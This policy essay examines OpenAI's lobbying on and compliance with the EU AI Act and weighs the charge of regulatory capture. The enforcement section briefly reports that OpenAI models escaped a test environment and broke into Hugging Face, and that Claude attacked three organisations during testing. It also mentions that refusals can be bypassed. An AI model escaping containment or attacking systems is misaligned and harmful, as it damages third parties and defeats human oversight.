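Nobody has tested Altman's claim about technical limits, because it concerned the high-risk requirements, which never applied to OpenAI's models as such. The company's later compliance with the lighter rules doesn't show that it could have met the high-risk requirements.

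These duties started to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them for new models only since 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in August 2027, as SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explained. That later date applies to GPT-4, the model at the centre of the 2023 argument, if OpenAI still offers it then. The EU has meanwhile postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028.

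### OpenAI's conduct in 2025 and 2026

When asked about the Act at a panel in Berlin in February 2025, Altman said, "We will comply with the law and respect the wishes of the European people," according to AFP's *OpenAI's Altman warns EU regulation may hold Europe back* (2025). He attached no condition this time, but he warned of "economic impacts that will become societal impacts" and said OpenAI wanted to release products in Europe as quickly as elsewhere. He was now warning of delays for European users, which is more believable than a warning that OpenAI would leave.

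On 11 July 2025 OpenAI announced that it would sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, provided that the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, approved the version then published. Companies can use the voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, and its chapter on safety and security applies to those with the most advanced models. OpenAI was the second leading developer to commit, after the French company Mistral, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

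Alongside its praise, OpenAI complained in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that regulation had too often taken the limelight in Europe, and it asked for compliance to be as simple as possible, especially for start-ups. It still signed the code. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had also signed by July 2026, while Meta had refused. Because the code is voluntary, OpenAI's signature is better evidence of cooperation than a promise to obey the law.

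OpenAI continued to lobby for simpler rules. Its *EU Economic Blueprint 2.0*, published in January 2026, warned that overlapping requirements and legal uncertainty could take resources away from safety. It proposed a one-year effort to align the definitions, taxonomies and thresholds in the EU's digital laws, and supported the Commission's wider plan to simplify them. The concern with definitions recalls Altman's comment to Reuters in 2023, but the company now presented its requests alongside a record of compliance and did not mention leaving the EU.

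On 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, OpenAI set out its position in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026). It had endorsed both the general-purpose code and a second code on labelling AI-generated content, and it described its testing, security and risk management as in line with the EU framework. It still wanted rules to be "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based". A company's account of its own compliance is weak evidence, but some of OpenAI's account can be checked. On its help page *EU AI Act*, OpenAI publishes its training-data summaries, accepts copyright complaints and tells customers how to detect its watermarks.

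### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand documents from OpenAI, examine its models and order it to reduce risks. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The Commission's AI Office, which does this work, sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

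In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported that its Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. On 11 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said it was high time for such companies to get their models under control. He added that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (AFP, quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In 2023 Altman had talked about OpenAI taking its products out of Europe, and the Commission can now order the company to do so.

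In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the breaches. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

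The breaches happened during testing, which poses a legal difficulty because the Act exempts research. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission could treat them as failures to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts had questioned in October whether the Act reaches that far. The answer may depend partly on the definition of a general-purpose AI model, which excludes work before release. In London, Altman had named that definition as something lawmakers could change, though there is no sign that he asked for this exclusion.

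## The charge of regulatory capture

Critics accused Altman of seeking regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry it governs rather than the public. Some thought he wanted strict licensing because it would keep out rivals. Others thought OpenAI wanted weak rules for itself. Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), which TIME published on 20 June, a week after Altman spoke in Singapore, gave this second group documents to cite. A company could want both, but the evidence is much better for the charge about weak rules.

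### What counts as capture

The idea owes most to the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry could seek subsidies, price-fixing or help against substitute products, but Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry, because a subsidy attracts new firms that then take a share of it. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the US airline regulator, which had not allowed a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

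Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Later writers have used it broadly. Dal Bó's research survey *Regulatory Capture* (2006) defined it as the process through which special interests affect state intervention "in any of its forms", according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). By that definition, almost any successful lobbying would count as capture.

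Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test. Anyone who alleges capture should define the public interest in terms that others could refute. They should then show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended this shift and helped to cause it. Showing that a company gained from a rule or had a motive to want it is not enough, because a rule that serves the public can also suit a company.

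The test also separates capture from lobbying, which is only an attempt to influence policy. The law professor Cary Coglianese explained in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* that anyone can observe lobbying, but to establish influence a researcher has to estimate what officials would have done without the lobbying. Even influence may do no harm, if a company talks a regulator out of a rule that would have cost far more than it was worth.

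In their book, Carpenter and Moss distinguish entry-barrier capture, the kind Stigler described, from corrosive capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. In its concluding chapter, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, they judge that pressure to weaken rules is probably now much more common than pressure to extend them.

### The licence as a barrier to entry

Samuel Crombie, a former product manager at Microsoft AI, and Jack Nicastro of the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market group, accused Altman of regulatory capture in an essay for Econlib, an economics website. They described the licences, safety rules and tests he had proposed to the Senate as "hurdles, obstacles, and barriers to entry". Their argument has four premises: licences raise the cost of entry, OpenAI could bear that cost, the company asked for licences for that reason, and governments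 would agree.

Licences raise the cost of entry, even when they are worth having. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's example of new medicines, which large drug companies can afford to prove safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can. The US banking reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their compliance costs drove many small banks out of business. A requirement to test AI models before release could have a similar effect, whatever Altman intended.

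OpenAI could certainly have paid to comply with licensing rules. Crombie and Nicastro point out that it needed tens of thousands of specialised chips at about $40,000 each, so even 10,000 of them would cost $400 million. But this also weakens their case, because any rival able to spend that much on chips could also afford auditors and lawyers. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, quotes an economist at a US think tank who made this point, saying that the idea of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". A licence would add a serious obstacle only if the agency refused applications or took a long time over them, which is possible, but Altman didn't ask for that.

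Open-source projects probably had the most to fear from licensing, since they cannot recall a published model. Several people with a stake in open models accused the industry of capture in 2023. Wei and colleagues list Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen among corporate figures whose accusations "seem to serve their own interests". Hugging Face hosted open models and Meta released them. Their interest doesn't make them wrong, and it is some evidence that licensing would have burdened them more than OpenAI, which kept GPT-4's weights private.

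The argument is weakest on motive. Crombie and Nicastro infer motive from OpenAI's incentives. The company adopted a capped-profit structure in 2019 and therefore had investors who would gain from protection. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, an incentive is only a reason to investigate. The essay also faults Altman for not naming specific dangers, but he had told the senators about models that could help create biological agents or copy themselves onto the internet. OpenAI's main lobbying document in Europe, the White Paper of September 2022, does not ask for licences.

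Governments did not oblige, either, since neither the US nor the EU introduced licences. At most, then, Altman attempted entry-barrier capture and failed.

### Replies to the entry-barrier argument

Altman's proposed capability threshold exempted small firms, but only until they could compete with GPT-4's successors, and an incumbent has little to fear from a start-up that stays small. His defenders can therefore use the exemption to rebut the claim that he wanted to crush small businesses, but not the claim that he wanted fewer large rivals.

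A more persuasive argument against the charge is that the rules would have bound OpenAI first. GPT-4 was among the most capable models in the world, and its successor was a likely early candidate for a licence. A company that wants protection does not usually propose an agency with the power to shut down its most important project. But the first company through a new system can influence the tests. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, which costs them little and forces "competitors … to be operating at that level".

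Sincere belief in the danger explains the request equally well. Altman had spoken publicly of existential risk, and someone who thought a future model might help make a new pathogen would want it checked before release. He could also have had both motives. In his 2025 testimony, he called a European-style system of prior approval "disastrous". This change fits neither motive very well, because a barrier to entry would still have been useful to OpenAI and the danger he described had not gone away. It may simply reflect Washington's turn against regulation.

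The technology industry's lobbying history also gives some reason to doubt the charge. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which itself opposes a central AI regulator, finds that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades. They have more often exploited existing rules. The paper expects other groups, such as lawyers, teachers and media companies whose work AI threatens, to try to influence a regulator too. Other companies' past restraint is only weak evidence about OpenAI, but it lowers the initial likelihood that OpenAI sought regulation to keep out competitors.

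### What OpenAI asked the EU to change

The charge that OpenAI wanted weak rules is based on documents that Perrigo obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. TIME published the White Paper in full.

In June 2022 three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels for the first time. According to the official record, the employees were worried that "more systems, by default, would be categorized as high-risk". A Commission source told Perrigo that officials got the impression that OpenAI, like larger technology companies, feared overregulation. The employees did not ask outright for lighter treatment. "OpenAI did not tell us what good regulation should look like," the source said.

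Three months later the company did so in the seven-page White Paper it sent to officials at the Commission and the Council. The company made five main requests. TIME compared some of them with what it called the final text of the Act, but the text the Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 was its position for negotiations with the member states.

| Subject | OpenAI's request, September 2022 | Parliament's text, June 2023 |
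|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI | Exempt providers that prohibit high-risk uses, assess misuse and take reasonable steps against it | No automatic high-risk label, but separate duties for foundation models |
| Realistic AI-generated content | Drop an amendment that would make systems high-risk if their output could pass as authentic, and rely on labelling | Amendment dropped |
| Education and employment | Limit the high-risk label to systems that make decisions about people or evaluate them | An exemption close to what OpenAI wanted |
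| Safety updates | Let providers make them without a new official assessment | TIME reported no change |
| List of high-risk uses | Make it quicker to add uses and remove them | TIME reported no change |

The request on general-purpose AI concerned a draft that France had written while it chaired the Council. Article 4.c exempted a provider that explicitly ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, unless the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI objected that this would reward companies for not investigating misuse, because a provider that did so would acquire such reasons and lose the exemption.

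OpenAI proposed to delete the second clause and add two conditions to the first. To qualify for the exemption, a provider would also have to perform "periodic assessments to understand the possibility of misuse" and implement "reasonable mitigation measures". The objection was good, and the two conditions would have required more of providers than adding a line to the instructions. But OpenAI did not specify in its proposal who would judge whether the measures were reasonable. A company could have met all three conditions largely by doing what OpenAI said it already did.

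Daniel Leufer, a policy analyst at the digital-rights group Access Now, reviewed the White Paper for TIME. "What they're saying is basically: trust us to self-regulate," he said. He found it confusing that OpenAI asked politicians for regulation and boasted about its safety measures, but refused when anyone proposed making those measures the legal minimum.

The requests on education and employment were narrower. OpenAI accepted that a system used as a main input to hiring decisions should be classed as high-risk, but it wanted to exclude tools that draft a job description or suggest exam questions for a person to edit. Leufer said the exemption that lawmakers later added "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI", since it covers systems that merely help people decide.

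The amendment on realistic content would have applied much more broadly. It covered text that could "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic", which GPT-3 could produce on almost any subject. OpenAI argued that the Act's separate duty to tell people when they were dealing with AI was enough. After the Parliament dropped the amendment, Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, told Perrigo: "They got what they asked for." She thought OpenAI had used the public benefits of AI "to mask their financial interest in watering down the regulation".

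OpenAI was less successful on general-purpose AI itself. It avoided the high-risk label but not the Parliament's duties for foundation models, including risk assessments. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported the separate category for these models, so the outcome was acceptable to the company, though stricter than the exemption it had requested.

OpenAI met the Commission again on 31 March 2023 and demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features. An employee stressed the importance of "learning by operating", the company's term for releasing a model and adjusting it based on how people use it. OpenAI also told officials that it could instruct a model to refuse requests for information on making dangerous substances. Perrigo added that researchers had shown how to get around such refusals. The published extracts from this meeting contain no request to change the Act, so they are better evidence of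 how OpenAI presented itself than of what it asked for.

OpenAI defended the White Paper as a response to a request from EU policymakers. A spokesperson said the company had explained how it deployed systems like GPT-3 and commented on the draft at the time, which had since "evolved substantially". OpenAI wrote the paper before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman asked for licences, so the two positions concerned models of very different power. But in London Altman repeated the objection to the high-risk label, this time for GPT-4, so the company had not dropped it as its models improved.

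### Whether OpenAI caused the changes

The documents show that OpenAI lobbied for lighter rules and that lawmakers later adopted some of what it wanted. Larger organisations were asking for similar changes, so the documents don't prove that OpenAI's lobbying was the reason.

In the summer of 2022, Google told the offices of EU commissioners that general-purpose systems were "purpose neutral" and "not themselves high-risk", according to TIME's *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe’s AI Rules*. Microsoft co-signed an industry letter that year arguing that the AI Act needed no specific section on general-purpose AI, because suppliers could not predict everything customers would build. On 27 September, ten trade associations led by the Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2022) urged the EU to leave general-purpose AI out of the Act altogether, which went further than what OpenAI had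 asked for that month.

In October 2022, the US government also warned in an informal paper that risk-management duties for every general-purpose provider would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible" (quoted in Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers*, 2022). Officials in Brussels had therefore heard the argument about technical limits from a government seven months before Altman made it in London.

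With all this pressure, the Parliament might well have made the same changes if OpenAI had sent nothing. The company most plausibly influenced the exemption for tools such as job-description writers, because the White Paper gave such specific examples. Even there, Leufer described a close match between the request and the result but did not identify a lawmaker who acted on the request.

It is also unclear how the White Paper could have influenced the Parliament's text. OpenAI sent the paper to the Commission and the Council, but the Parliament wrote the text containing the changes that TIME credited to the company's lobbying. OpenAI may also have lobbied members of the Parliament, but the Commission's files would not necessarily show it. Drafting records or testimony from the members who wrote the amendments would be much better evidence.

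Lawmakers also had a reason to treat these models separately, because the Act sorted AI by use and a large language model has no single use. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, made this point to TIME, but lawmakers could have reached it without hearing from any company.

More than 50 institutions and experts pushed the other way in April 2023, signing an open letter against an exemption for general-purpose AI. They argued that only the original developers understood how a model was trained and could fix its faults, so it would be wrong to leave the burden to smaller firms further down the chain. This argument is the best reason to think that the changes OpenAI wanted could harm the public. It applies most strongly to a full exemption, which the Parliament did not grant.

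Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, had declared the industry's campaign a success before the tour. In *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), published in February, it reported that the Parliament and the Council had both postponed the question of general-purpose AI and narrowed the definition of AI. Four months later the Parliament approved duties for foundation models, so the lobbying may have won a delay but had not kept these models out of the law.

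Industry certainly had more access to officials than other groups did. Bram Vranken, a researcher at the group, wrote in Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) that companies accounted for 66% of the meetings on AI held by members of the Parliament that year, up from 56% in 2019 to 2022. Among senior Commission officials the figure was 86%. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees later put the Commission's figure for the whole year at 77%. These figures don't show what officials conceded.

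Much of the later resistance came from Europe itself. According to Social Europe, the start-ups Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany pressed their governments to oppose rules for foundation models. Mistral had help from Cédric O, a former French minister. Trade associations also kept lobbying, and in September 2023 about 15 of them asked negotiators not to impose strict requirements on general-purpose systems, according to Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023). By then OpenAI was one of many lobbyists, and some of the others had closer ties to the governments that would vote on the law.

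OpenAI's intent and actions are well documented, and the Parliament's text moved partly toward the company's position. Nobody has shown that OpenAI caused this change or that the change harmed the public. The record therefore does not establish capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, but it does support a charge that OpenAI lobbied in its own interest and left its private requests out of its public message.

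### Research on capture in AI policy

In January and February 2024, before most AI rules existed, Wei and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews with people from government, universities, think tanks and campaign groups. They asked what captured policy would look like and how companies were trying to influence policy. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Most interviewees worked in the United States, and nobody the researchers contacted was then working at a company developing general-purpose AI.

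Most interviewees feared that industry would secure weak rules or none. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and one of them thought developers were not yet trying to build barriers, because they still had to turn their products into a successful business. The fear of weak rules is closer to the charge based on TIME's documents than to the argument about licences. It also differs from the focus of the public debate in 2023, which Wei and colleagues thought had concentrated too much on barriers to entry.

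Interviewees mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider, more often than any other channel. It came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academic research in 10 and the control of information in nine. Seven mentioned the status of technology executives, whose views officials may adopt because they want to be close to what one interviewee called "the cool tech CEO".

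These findings are relevant to the tour, although the study did not cover it. Altman met national leaders for an hour at a time and spoke to full halls, and he could affect what his listeners worried about without asking for any amendment. His emphasis on future superintelligence might have drawn attention away from rules for existing products. Such influence is even harder to prove than the effect of a White Paper, because it leaves no text to compare with the law.

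Most interviewees did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, and Wei and colleagues warned against concluding that it had. The researchers used a small sample, chosen partly for convenience, so the numbers reflect which practices informed people had in mind, not how often each occurred. Interviewees also spoke mainly about the United States, which had little AI law for industry to capture.

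Birhane, Angius and colleagues are more alarmed than earlier researchers. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), they searched news coverage of major international AI events for signs of corporate influence. They looked for 27 patterns of "corporate capture" already known from other industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, and compared the AI companies' methods with those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. They found 249 instances, often accompanied by the claim that regulation stifles innovation.

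The study covers far more cases than 17 interviews could, but it counts lobbying techniques, whereas Wei and colleagues define capture by a policy outcome that harms the public. A company can use a known technique and fail to change policy. News reports also favour the largest companies and the most public events, so they probably miss quiet work on technical details, such as the wording of Article 4.c.

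Industry lobbying continued after the EU adopted the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German watchdog, reported that large technology companies had pressed the Commission to weaken the code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*. The groups thought the companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" from early in the drafting. OpenAI later signed the code, which it could have done because the rules were reasonable or because the industry had already shaped them to suit itself.
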